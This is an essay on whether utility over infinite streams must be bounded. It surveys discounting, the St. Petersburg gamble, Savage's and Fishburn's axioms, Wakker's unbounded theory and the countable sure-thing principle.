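# Must utility over infinite streams be bounded? The arguments for a bound and what it costs

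## Infinite streams, gambles and bounded utility

An infinite stream is an endless sequence of outcomes, one for each period, such as a household's consumption each year or the days of a life that never ends. Economists use streams to study saving and growth, and decision theorists use them to ask how an agent who lives forever should choose. Both use a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better streams. The function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers, and unbounded otherwise. Mathematicians first asked whether utility must be bounded in the eighteenth century, because of a puzzle about gambling for money. Since then there have been several proofs that it must be, from assumptions that look quite different from one another.

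Two kinds of score need separate names. Period utility, written u(c), is the value of a single period's outcome c. Stream utility, written U, is the value of the whole stream. The usual way to get from the first to the second is the discounted sum,

U = u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.95, a good period that begins one period from now counts for 95% of the same period today, and one that begins fourteen periods from now counts for a little under half. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, a survey of the ways economists score streams, put the dominance of this formula down to its mathematical simplicity. Its plausibility, they think, came second.

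### How stream utility becomes unbounded

Suppose that no period can be worth more than 1. The best possible stream then has a utility of 1 in every period, and its discounted total is S = 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + … Everything after the first term is the same series multiplied by 0.95, so S = 1 + 0.95S, which gives S = 20. No stream can have a discounted total above 20. Most of that total comes from the early periods, and all the periods after the first hundred can add at most about 0.12.

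The cap requires both the ceiling on period utility and the discount. If period utility equals consumption, with no ceiling, then a stream with a million units in the first period and nothing afterwards has a utility of one million, and a larger first period gives a higher utility. Discounting doesn't restore the cap, because a large enough outcome outweighs any fixed discount. Logarithmic period utility is also unbounded, though it takes far more consumption to reach the same utility.

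Total utility can also be unbounded when every period is worth between 0 and 1, if later periods are not discounted. A thousand periods worth 1 each, followed by nothing, total 1,000, and a million total a million, so duration alone can push the total past any limit. This version troubles people who think it arbitrary to care less about a day because it comes later.

Utility can be unbounded without ever being infinite. Among streams with only finitely many good periods, the undiscounted sum is always finite, but no finite number caps it. With infinitely many good periods, the sum can be infinite, so a stream that is good in every period gets the same total as one that is good in every second period. Discounted sums can also diverge. If period utility equals consumption, consumption grows by 10% a period and the discount factor is 0.95, each term is 4.5% larger than the one before it (1.1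 × 0.95 = 1.045), so the series diverges. Becker and Boyd at first assume that period utility is bounded, which makes the discounted sum converge.

Utility can stay bounded even when all periods are treated equally. One could score a stream by its long-run average, which Becker and Boyd give as an example of a utility function. If every period lies between 0 and 1, so does the average. But no finite number of periods affects the average, so a million wonderful years followed by nothing score 0, the same as nothing from the start.

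### The St. Petersburg gamble

A gamble is a probability distribution over outcomes, which here may be whole streams. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a half chance of a stream worth 10 and a half chance of one worth 2 has an expected utility of 6. The sum is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes, but it may not be when there are infinitely many. The St. Petersburg gamble is the standard example.

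A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player receives a stream worth 2ⁿ. Under the undiscounted sum, this could be 2ⁿ good periods followed by nothing. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound. Yet the player has a 1/2 chance of getting only two good periods and a 3/4 chance of getting at most four.

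With the cap of 20, the puzzle does not arise. Prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 are still available, but the fifth would have to be worth 32, and no stream is worth that much. If every prize from the fifth on is the best possible stream, worth 20, the gamble's expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 20/16, or 5.25.

*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that every prize in the gamble is finite and only the expectation is infinite, so nobody has to hand out an infinite prize. The entry also reports the philosopher James Joyce's awkward conclusion that the gamble is strictly better than every one of its own payoffs. On this reckoning, a player who had just won a million good periods, or a billion, would give them up to play again. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected that anyone who offers the gamble is lying, since no bank could cover it. He may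 well be right, but Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out that any nonzero chance of getting to play also has infinite expected utility, so even a small doubt about Jeffrey's objection brings the problem back.

The original prizes were coins. Nicolaus Bernoulli put a version with a die to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713, and in 1728 Gabriel Cramer of Geneva simplified it to coin tosses with prizes of 1 ducat, then 2, then 4, and so on. Cramer's first solution was a bounded utility function. He treated any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 17 million, as worth only 2²⁴, which brings the value of the gamble down to 13 ducats. He thought this assumption was not quite right, because a hundred million pleases people more than ten million, and offered the square root of the money as an alternative, which makes the gamble worth about 2.9 ducats. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel quoted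 Cramer's letter at the end of the paper that made the puzzle famous, published in St. Petersburg in 1738 and translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, Bernoulli (1954). Daniel argued that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The gamble is then worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

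Logarithmic utility gives a finite expected utility when the prizes double with each toss, but not when they grow fast enough. The Viennese mathematician Karl Menger raised the prize for n tosses until it multiplied the player's wealth by e to the power 2ⁿ. This adds exactly 2ⁿ to the logarithm of wealth, so the expected utility is infinite again. Any utility function without an upper bound has, for every n, some outcome worth at least 2ⁿ, so a similar game has infinite expected utility under any such function. Menger concluded that utility must have a bound.

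Menger had essentially finished the argument by 1923 and presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927, according to *The role of uncertainty in economics* (Menger, 1979), an English reprint of his essay. *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, a history of his work in the two fields, reports that the journal's editor, Hans Mayer, rejected the essay because it had too many mathematical formulas, and that it appeared in 1934 only after Oskar Morgenstern had taken over the journal.

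Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, disputes the result, arguing that Menger added up the utility of the prizes but left out the ticket price. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a player who has it will refuse any price that could leave them with nothing, however large the prizes. In Menger's game the smallest payout is more than six times the player's wealth, and the highest acceptable price is just under e² (about 7.4) times that wealth. Peters is right about this, and Kenneth Arrow's 1951 summary of Menger, according to which the player would pay any finite sum, is wrong for the logarithm. But this defends unbounded utility only against gambles that someone has to buy, and only because the logarithm has no lower bound. For infinite streams, the choice that matters is between a sure stream and the gamble, with no price to pay, and the gamble still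 beats every sure stream on offer.

### Why a bare ranking has no bound

If all we know about an agent is how it ranks sure streams, with no gambles among the options, then the question of whether its utility is bounded has no content. Any utility function that fits the ranking can be made bounded by applying the arctangent, which always increases but never exceeds π/2, about 1.571. Three streams worth 10, 100 and 1,000 then have utilities of roughly 1.471, 1.561 and 1.570. The new function is bounded, but the order of all the streams is unchanged. Becker and Boyd give a more general theorem for the streams that lie between a fixed lower stream and a fixed upper one. If a ranking of these streams is complete, consistent and continuous, and never counts more consumption as worse, then a continuous utility function with values between 0 and 1 represents it.

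Gambles change this. Suppose the agent must choose between the stream worth 100 for certain and an even chance of the streams worth 10 and 1,000. On the original numbers, the gamble has an expected utility of 505, so the agent should prefer it. On the arctangent numbers, the gamble's expected utility is about 1.520, against 1.561 for the sure stream, so the agent should prefer the sure stream. The two functions rank all sure streams the same way but imply different choices here, so observing the choice tells them apart. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over gambles with finitely many outcomes satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent maximises, and that this function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Changing the zero point or unit never makes an unbounded function bounded, so on this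 scale there is a definite answer to whether the agent's utility is bounded.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not determine whether utility is bounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, along with those of the statistician Leonard Savage, among the axiom systems that entail a bound, but its argument does not establish this. The argument relies on the continuity axiom, under which, if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. It correctly concludes that no outcome can have infinite value, since even a tiny chance of such an outcome would beat B. But utility can be unbounded without any outcome having infinite value. An agent whose streams are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without end has such a utility function and can satisfy all four axioms over finite gambles.

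The argument succeeds if C is the St. Petersburg gamble itself. For that, someone must first require the agent to rank gambles with infinitely many prizes, and to rank them by expected utility or by some rule that has the same effect. Without such a requirement, the four axioms leave the agent's attitude to infinite gambles almost entirely open. (Savage's axioms are a different matter, and they do force a bound.)

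A scale can also come from the way periods combine. Tjalling Koopmans, an economist who worked on the theory of streams from 1960 onwards, studied utility functions that satisfy what is now the Koopmans equation,

U(stream) = W(first outcome, U(rest of stream)).

The aggregator W combines this period's outcome with the utility of everything that follows. For the discounted sum it is u(c) + δy, where y is the utility of the rest. If this aggregator is fixed, we can no longer replace utility with its arctangent. With δ = 0.95, a stream with a first period worth 10 and a continuation worth 100 has a utility of 10 + 95 = 105. The arctangent of 105 is about 1.561, but the same aggregator applied to the arctangent of the continuation gives about 11.48. The transformed function still ranks the streams correctly but doesn't satisfy the equation. Becker and Boyd report that, for streams of bounded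 consumption, Koopmans's axioms for the additive form leave only the zero point and the unit free, just as gambles do.

The utility scale that comes from adding up periods can differ from the one that comes from gambles. An agent could rank sure streams by the undiscounted number of good periods they contain and choose among gambles by the expected arctangent of that number. Its utility would then be unbounded on the first scale and bounded on the second, without inconsistency. A proof that utility is bounded on one scale therefore doesn't show whether it is bounded on the other, unless a further assumption links the two.

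### Closeness and the Lipschitz condition

Several of the theorems involve no gambles and rely on continuity over streams, which means roughly that streams that are close together must have similar utilities. The usual notions of closeness all agree for a fixed, finite number of periods, but not for infinite streams, where the choice among them matters a great deal.

In the product topology, a sequence of streams converges to a limit when the outcome in each period converges to that period's outcome in the limit. Suppose the nth stream has one good period, worth 1, in period n and is otherwise empty. Any given period is empty in all later streams (period 50, for example, is empty from the fifty-first stream onwards), so the sequence converges to the empty stream. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted sums are 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, approaching the empty stream's utility of 0.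 The undiscounted sum is 1 for every stream in the sequence but 0 for the limit, so it is discontinuous. Requiring continuity in this topology is therefore a substantive assumption about time, as Koopmans saw in 1960. Becker and Boyd call this continuity requirement a strong form of impatience, since changes in consumption far enough in the future must cease to affect utility.

A Lipschitz condition limits how much the aggregator W can change for each unit of change in the utility of the rest of the stream. For u(c) + 0.95y the limit is 0.95, so if the utility of the future rises by 1, the utility of the whole stream rises by 0.95. One way to try to calculate U is to substitute the Koopmans equation into itself repeatedly, starting from a guess about the utility of the distant future. A limit below 1 makes the effect of that guess shrink with each substitution. With a limit of 0.95, guesses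 of 0 and 100 give answers that differ by only 100 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6, after a hundred substitutions, and the answers converge to the same U as the substitutions continue. With the undiscounted aggregator u(c) + y, the limit is 1 and the difference stays at 100.

The condition makes the calculation converge, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is bounded. When period utility is at most 1, a ceiling B on stream utility has to satisfy B = 1 + 0.95B, which again gives B = 20. When period utility equals consumption and consumption has no limit, stream utility is unbounded, even though the aggregator has the same Lipschitz limit of 0.95.

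## Savage's dominance axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a gamble as given, which suits coins and dice. Leonard Savage wanted a theory that also covers elections and horse races, where the probabilities are not given. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954) starts from states of the world, each detailed enough to determine the outcome of every choice. An act assigns an outcome to each state. A bet on a horse is an act, and so is a game in which a run of coin tosses determines which stream the player receives. The agent ranks acts, and Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from that ranking.

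### What the first six axioms deliver

Savage called his axioms P1 to P7. P1 requires the agent to rank all acts completely and consistently. Any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, even one with infinitely many different outcomes, and this matters a great deal to whether utility must be bounded. P2, the sure-thing principle, makes the choice between two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Under P3, a better outcome remains better whatever event it comes with, provided the agent thinks the event possible. Under P4, an agent who would rather bet on rain than on snow for a small prize would also rather bet on rain for a large one. P5 rules out indifference between all acts.

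P6 is a continuity axiom. If g is better than f, P6 requires that, for any outcome, however wonderful or terrible, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that replacing what f or g yields on that event with the chosen outcome leaves g better. So no outcome can be infinitely good or infinitely bad. Savage noted that Pascal thought salvation was infinitely good, and that people often call death infinitely bad, though nobody who would cross the street to greet a friend treats it that way.

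These six axioms give every event a unique probability. They also guarantee non-overlapping events with probabilities of exactly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the St. Petersburg gamble can be constructed without a coin. They also yield a utility function whose expected value ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes. For such acts, Savage had recovered von Neumann and Morgenstern's result without assuming any probabilities.

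One could stop at finitely many outcomes. Savage pointed out that a human life almost certainly ends within a thousand years, so its length, rounded to the nearest second, has only finitely many possible values. He allowed infinitely many outcomes mainly for convenience, as geometers allow a line to have infinitely many points. But if lives have no maximum length, a theory limited to finitely many outcomes leaves out gambles that matter.

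### The seventh axiom

P7 covers the remaining acts. If every outcome that g could yield is at least as good as f as a whole, then g is at least as good as f. The same holds for "at least as bad", and both versions hold conditionally on any event. Savage thought this was in the spirit of the sure-thing principle. P7 is stronger than ordinary dominance, which compares the outcomes of two acts state by state. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, call it strong dominance. Fishburn later used a version that applies only when every outcome of g is strictly better than f. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, proves that this version implies Savage's.

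Savage gave an example of an agent who satisfies P1 to P6 but not P7. Suppose a positive integer will be drawn. Each integer has probability 0, but the even integers together have probability 1/2. (Savage's axioms allow this because they require probabilities to add up only over finitely many events.) Outcomes have utilities from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The agent values an act at its expected utility plus a bonus equal to the probability of an outcome arbitrarily close to 1. Let f yield utility 0 on odd numbers and 1 − 1/n on each even number n. Its expected utility and its bonus are both 1/2, so the agent values it at 1, which is more than any single outcome. Now raise the utility on odd numbers to 1/2. The agent values the improved act at 3/4 + 1/2 = 5/4, and so prefers it to f. But the agent also prefers f to every outcome the improved act could yield, so P7 requires the agent not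 to prefer the improved act to f.

Utility is bounded in this example, and Savage did not suspect that P7 had anything to do with bounds. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, reports that when Savage wrote the first edition, he had the impression that the seven axioms did not imply a bound. Savage also explained why he would not assume one. Statisticians often let the penalty for a wrong estimate grow with the square of the error, which has no limit. He thought this unrealistic for enormous errors but too convenient to rule out, so he advised handling unbounded utility with caution. Some years later, he and Fishburn together found that the axioms do imply a bound. Fishburn published the proof in 1970 and called it essentially Savage's, and Savage added a footnote to the 1972 edition saying that the discovery had surprised him.

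### The proof

Suppose utility has no upper bound. Take non-overlapping events B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each n there is a stream worth at least 2ⁿ, and for simplicity, assume it is worth exactly 2ⁿ. Act f yields the stream worth 2ⁿ if Bₙ occurs. This is the St. Petersburg gamble, but the proof never assigns it an expected utility, finite or infinite. Act g is the same as f, except that if B₁ occurs it yields the stream worth 4 instead of 2.

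1. Act f is better than any single stream. Take a stream worth 100, and let a capped version of f pay at most 2¹⁰⁰, replacing every larger prize with that one. The capped act has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of 101, so it is better than the stream worth 100. And f is at least as good as the capped act. The two differ only when f pays more than 2¹⁰⁰, and given that event every outcome of f is better than the capped prize, so P7 applies. A higher cap does the same for a stream worth a million, or any other number.
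2. Act g is better than any single stream, for the same reason.
3. Since f is better than every outcome of g, P7 makes f at least as good as g. Since g is better than every outcome of f, P7 also makes g at least as good as f. The agent must therefore be indifferent between them.
4. But f and g agree everywhere outside B₁, and on B₁, which has a probability of 1/2, g pays more. By P2 and P3, g is strictly better than f, which contradicts step 3.

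So utility has an upper bound, and a mirror-image argument with ever worse streams gives it a lower one.

Step 1 repeats Joyce's awkward conclusion, which is not a contradiction by itself. When we compare f with itself, P7 implies only that f is at least as good as f. To derive a contradiction, we need two such gambles, one clearly better than the other.

Someone who favors unbounded utility could take this as a reason to doubt P7. A reader commenting on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, an online guide to the axioms, at first found P7 self-evident but then thought of St. Petersburg tickets at two prices, $1 and $2. If utility is linear in money, every possible payout from the $1 ticket, less its price, is worse than the $2 ticket as a whole. P7 then makes the $1 ticket no better than the $2 one, although its buyer ends up a dollar richer whatever happens. P7 may be at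 fault here, because it compares what one ticket actually pays with the other ticket before the draw, and any payout is worth less than a ticket that has not yet been drawn.

### How little dominance the result needs

Giving up P7 is not enough to allow unbounded utility, because much weaker dominance axioms also lead to a bound. Fishburn proves this for an agent whose probabilities are given, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern. The agent ranks all countable mixtures of gambles, and the ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each gamble has a real-numbered value. The only dominance axiom compares gambles with sure outcomes. If every prize in a gamble is better than some outcome y, the gamble is not worse than y, and if every prize is worse than y, the gamble is not better than y.

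The St. Petersburg gamble is a half chance of a stream worth 2 and a half chance of the rest of the game, which is in turn a half chance of a stream worth 4 and a half chance of what remains after that, and so on. After n steps, the value of the whole gamble is n plus 1/2ⁿ times the value of what remains. Every remaining prize is better than an empty stream, which is worth 0, so by the dominance axiom what remains is worth at least 0. The value of the gamble is therefore at least n for every n, so it cannot be a real number.

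Fishburn also shows that without even this weak dominance condition, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not force a bound, even when they apply to every countable gamble. He constructs a ranking of all countable gambles over prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and it satisfies those axioms. But the ranking gives some infinite gambles a value of 0, although their worst prize is worth at least 1. An agent with these preferences would turn down such a gamble for a sure prize that the gamble was certain to match or beat. I don't think this is a serious way to keep unbounded utility.

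According to Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993), Kenneth Arrow found in 1971 that axioms similar to Savage's also bound utility. Arrow used an axiom called monotone continuity, which applies to any sequence of events where each is contained in the one before and no state belongs to all of them. The events that an act f pays more than 2, more than 4, more than 8 and so on form such a sequence. If an act g is better than f, then replacing the outcomes of either act with one fixed outcome, on a late enough event in the sequence, must leave g better.

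Given monotone continuity, ordinary state-by-state dominance can replace P7 in the argument. The improved St. Petersburg act g is better than f, so g must still be better if it is changed to pay nothing in states where its prize would exceed some large amount. But the changed act has a finite expected utility, and f is better than any such act. This is because f is at least as good in every state as its own capped versions, whose expected utilities grow without limit as the cap rises. The argument also assumes the sure-thing principle and a complete ranking that includes f and g.

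### Tiny chances of ever larger prizes

A bound can also come from continuity over gambles, without a dominance axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom keeps the prizes fixed and varies only their probabilities. Economists often use a stronger condition, closure under weak convergence, which lets the prizes vary too. A sequence of gambles converges weakly to a limit if the expected value of every bounded, continuous function of the outcome converges to its expected value under the limit. A ranking is closed under weak convergence if, whenever each gamble in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's.

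Suppose an agent's utility is the undiscounted number of good periods. Let the nth gamble give a 1/n chance of 2n good periods and otherwise an empty stream. Its expected utility is always 2, so the agent prefers it to one good period for certain. For any function with values between −50 and 50, the 1/n chance shifts the expected value by at most 100/n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the gambles converge weakly to the empty stream. If the ranking is closed, the empty stream must then be at least as good as one good period, which is false. Any unbounded utility function allows a similar construction. If utility is capped at 20, a 1/n chance of a prize adds at most 20/n to expected utility, and the conflict disappears.

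Conversely, if utility is bounded and continuous, then expected utilities converge whenever the gambles converge weakly, because weak convergence means that the expectation of every bounded, continuous function converges. So if an agent satisfies independence, meaning that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses their order, its preferences are closed under weak convergence exactly when its utility function is bounded and continuous.

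Foldes and Grandmont published results of this kind in 1972, for agents who rank all probability distributions. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, notes that the bound follows even if the agent ranks only gambles with finitely many prizes. Each gamble in the example has only two. So declining to rank gambles with infinitely many prizes lets an agent escape Savage's argument but not this one.

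But the continuity condition is hard to defend to someone who doesn't already accept a bound. Weak convergence is defined using only bounded functions, so under it a one-in-a-million chance of two million good periods is very close to no chance of anything. The two sides disagree about whether a large enough prize can make up for a small probability, so the condition assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Hosoya, who needs unbounded utility for other purposes, uses a weaker condition. He covers the outcomes with a growing sequence of sets (for money, these could be amounts up to 1, up to 2, and so on) and requires closure only for gambles whose prizes all lie within one of the sets. The prizes in the example eventually leave every such set, so the condition does not apply to them. Together with independence, the weaker condition guarantees a continuous utility function but not a bounded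 one.

### Restricting the gambles to be ranked

The proof from P7 and Fishburn's argument from weaker dominance both need the agent to rank the St. Petersburg gamble. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) drops this requirement. The agent ranks only the gambles in a convex set, a set that contains every mixture of any two of its members. Mixing sure streams finitely many times cannot produce the St. Petersburg gamble, so a convex set can contain every sure stream without containing that gamble. Fishburn's axioms hold exactly when some utility function ranks the gambles in the set by their expected utilities, all of which are finite.

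The set may still include gambles with infinitely many prizes. If a player receives n good periods with probability 1/2ⁿ, the number of good periods has no upper limit, but the expected number is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which is 2. An agent with unbounded utility can rank this gamble.

Wakker does the same for Savage's theory, where the agent's probabilities also come from its preferences. The agent must rank all acts with finitely many outcomes. It may rank others too, as long as enough of their capped versions are also available. Savage's axioms carry over to this smaller collection, several of them in a form that concerns only acts with finitely many outcomes. P7 needs a slightly stronger form, because it has less force when there are fewer acts to compare. Wakker then adds two conditions:

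- Every act is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. This excludes the St. Petersburg gamble, which is better than all of them.
- If an act is better than some act with finitely many outcomes, then it remains better after a high enough cap on its prizes. If it is worse, it remains worse after a low enough floor under its losses. Wakker calls this truncation-continuity.

Truncation-continuity deals with acts whose expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the St. Petersburg prize is a gain or a loss. The expected utility of this act is undefined, but an agent could still judge it exactly as good as an empty stream, which would satisfy the condition that every act has a finite equivalent. But any cap on the gains leaves an infinite expected loss. Truncation-continuity therefore excludes the original act, because the capped act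 is worse than every act with finitely many outcomes, however bad.

Wakker proves from these conditions that the agent maximises expected utility, that every act it ranks has a finite expected utility, and that utility need not be bounded. The theory therefore covers normal distributions of utility, which have no largest or smallest value and which statisticians use routinely. Utility is supposed to be derived from the agent's preferences, so an axiom that excluded every gamble with infinite expected utility would be circular. A review of *Unbounded expected utility and continuity*, Nielsen's 1984 paper on the same problem, describes this as the main difficulty. Wakker's conditions avoid it because they refer only to preferences, so an observer could also test them in principle.

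Other economists had attributed the bound mainly to P6 and P7. Wakker attributes it to P1's requirement of a complete ranking of all acts, since that is the only one of Savage's requirements that his theorem gives up. This reason is not conclusive, because when several assumptions contradict each other, giving up any one of them may remove the contradiction. Fishburn's strange ranking shows that giving up dominance can also remove it. Wakker's better argument is that he knows of no sensible complete ranking of acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. If none exists, requiring one is unreasonable.

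### What exclusion costs

The agent has a probability for each event Bₙ in the excluded gamble and a utility for each prize. It can rank the game that stops after ten tosses, or after a million, but it does not rank the game that never stops. In Savage's theory, any assignment of outcomes to states is an act, so the only obvious reason to leave this gamble unranked is that ranking it causes trouble.

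Which gambles the agent must exclude also depends on its tastes. The theory covers the original St. Petersburg game, with money prizes that double, if the agent has logarithmic utility, but not if it values money linearly. Wakker describes a partial remedy that Ryan found in 1974. If money can't be negative and the agent is averse to risk, every gamble with a finite expected amount of money also has a finite expected utility. One can then specify a safe collection of gambles without knowing the agent's exact utility function, though the collection leaves out some gambles that the agent could have ranked.

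*Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, defends exclusion by comparing expected utility to the area under a curve. Some curves have no well-defined area, and mathematicians accept this instead of insisting that the real numbers are bounded. A critic in the comments compares the move to escaping Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting by leaving out the elections that cause problems. The critic gives a small credence to being offered such games and has preferences about them, so a theory that excludes them ignores some of the critic's beliefs and preferences.

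The critic's objection gains force from Hájek and Smithson's point that any nonzero chance of playing the St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that taking a new job will lead to the game. Taking the job is then an excluded act, and the theory can't rank it against staying put. If the agent sees such a chance in everything it might do, the theory ranks none of its options. Exclusion works well if the agent is certain that the troublesome gambles will never arise, but less well if it only thinks them very unlikely.

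Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, also discussed in the essay, makes the restriction look more natural. In this theory, the agent ranks ways the world might be and cannot build new gambles at will from events and prizes. Utility can be unbounded without any outcome or gamble having infinite utility, because the St. Petersburg gamble doesn't occur in any world that satisfies the axioms. This still assumes something about what the agent thinks possible, but the assumption is part of the description of the agent's world and not a gap in its preferences.

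The essay's own proposal excludes only gambles whose expected utility is undefined, and assigns the St. Petersburg gamble infinite utility. The author calls gambles with infinite utility second-class citizens because they all tie. Petrograd, a version of the St. Petersburg gamble that pays one unit more whatever happens, is then no better than the original. The author acknowledges that Savage's sure-thing principle fails for these gambles.

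## The countable sure-thing principle

Savage explained his sure-thing principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy property before a presidential election. If he would buy given a Republican win, and would also buy given a Democratic win, he should buy without waiting for the result. The countable sure-thing principle extends this to an infinite list of events, each with a positive probability, exactly one of which must happen. If option B is at least as good as option A given every event on the list, B is at least as good overall. If B is also better given at least one of them, B is better overall.

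Unlike P7, this principle correctly ranks a $1 ticket above a $2 ticket for the same St. Petersburg draw. It compares the tickets given the same result, and the cheaper one is better whatever the result. But it still conflicts with unbounded utility when the tickets are for separate draws. Russell and Isaacs show this in *Infinite Prospects* (2020) with a story about a woman called Lin.

### Lin's wasted trip

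Lin values money linearly. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected value, and she prefers one option to another if it is certain to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. She owns ticket A for a St. Petersburg game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. She prefers the ticket to every version of the game that stops early, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum.

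Someone in Long Beach offers to swap Lin's ticket A for ticket B, which is for the same game played with another coin, and to add $100. The trip costs $50, so going and swapping would leave her with ticket B and $50. Lin prefers this to keeping ticket A, and sets out. At the door, she sees on her phone that ticket B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so the ticket is worth $16. The swap would now get her $116, but ticket A, whose result she doesn't know, is still worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps ticket A and goes home, having spent $50 on the trip.

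Lin would have turned back whatever the result, even if ticket B had paid a billion dollars, so her choices are certain to leave her $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home. The story assumes that she prefers ticket B plus $50 to ticket A. If she doesn't, and her ranking is complete, she must prefer ticket A plus $50 to ticket B, and the same story works with the tickets swapped.

If Lin foresaw all this, she would stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe another case in which she loses money even with foresight. The owner of ticket B is coming to visit. He will tell her what ticket A pays and then offer her ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100. Lin knows that she will accept once she hears what ticket A pays. For now she considers the tickets equivalent, so she sees the swap as a loss of $100 and pays $50 to prevent the visit. Yet she could have let him come and refused the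 swap, which would have cost her nothing.

Lin's preferences conflict with the countable sure-thing principle. Given any particular result for ticket A, that ticket is worth a fixed sum and ticket B is worth more, so the principle implies that ticket B is better outright. The same reasoning, starting from any particular result for ticket B, implies that ticket A is better outright, but Lin can't strictly prefer each ticket to the other.

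Giving the ticket an infinite utility does not help. A prize that is better than every finite sum is also better than the ticket, because the ticket always pays a finite sum. Any other prize is no better than some finite sum, so it is worse than the ticket. So no sure prize is exactly as good as the ticket, even if we allow prizes of infinite amounts of money, or amounts measured by some more exotic kind of number.

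### From finitely many cases to infinitely many

Russell and Isaacs defend the countable principle with the usual arguments for Savage's finite one. An agent that violates the finite principle can, like Lin, make a plan, learn something, change its mind, and end up with a result certain to be worse than another it could have had. If this is a reason to accept the finite principle, the number of things the agent might have learned seems irrelevant. Questions with no finite list of possible answers are also ordinary. For example, nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of what might be outside.

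Other arguments concern the value of information. I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that, under suitably ideal conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information. Lin does have a reason, because before the trip she would rather commit herself to the swap than learn ticket B's result and then decide. She would also have to ignore good advice. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and values has seen ticket B's result, and can't reveal it but can tell her what to do. The friend will tell her to keep ticket A whatever the result was. Lin knows this in advance and still prefers to swap.

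Some philosophers reject the finite principle too. Lara Buchak, for example, allows agents to care about risk in ways that violate it. Others hold that rationality applies only to choices at a single moment, so a person can make two choices that are each reasonable even though their combined result is disastrous. Russell and Isaacs claim only that such doubts count equally against both principles, and do not claim to refute these views.

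I think Russell and Isaacs are mostly right about this, but the countable principle is more restrictive than the finite one. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, every agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the finite principle, whether or not its utility is bounded. The countable principle excludes some of these agents, including ones whose preferences looked sensible until we considered the St. Petersburg gamble. Russell and Isaacs also accept that some arguments for the finite principle, such as those about average results in the long run, are hard to extend to the countable one.

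### A gamble that is better than itself

Lin's story relies on a complete ranking. A proof that appeared online in 2022 needs neither completeness nor transitivity, and it doesn't mention a utility function. Its outcomes can be streams with 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on good periods and nothing else, valued without discounting. It makes three assumptions:

- Each stream is worse than an even chance of the next stream or the empty one. One good period for certain is worse than an even chance of three or none, three are worse than an even chance of nine or none, and so on. The empty stream is worse than an even chance of one good period or none.
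- If we replace every part of a mixture with something better, the whole mixture becomes better, even if it has infinitely many parts. This is the countable principle in a form that applies to probabilities instead of events.
- No two gambles are each better than the other. In particular, no gamble is better than itself.

Let L be the gamble described by the first two columns of this table. The third column shows what replaces each stream.

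| Chance | Good periods in L | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

1. By the first assumption, every replacement is better than the stream it replaces.
2. By the second assumption, the gamble made up of the replacements is better than L.
3. In the new gamble, the chance of one good period is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the chance of nine is half of 1/8, or 1/16. Every row also gives half its chance to the empty stream, which makes 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in total.
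4. These are exactly the chances in L. The new gamble is L, so L is better than itself, which contradicts the third assumption.

The same contradiction arises when the chances are not even. Suppose a 99% chance of the next stream, and otherwise the empty one, is always better than the present stream for certain. The contradiction then follows from a gamble that gives the first stream a 1% chance and each later stream 99% of the chance of the one before. To avoid it, an agent must at some point refuse a larger prize, however large, because the chance of winning is slightly lower. This is the timidity that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas discuss in a closely related argument.

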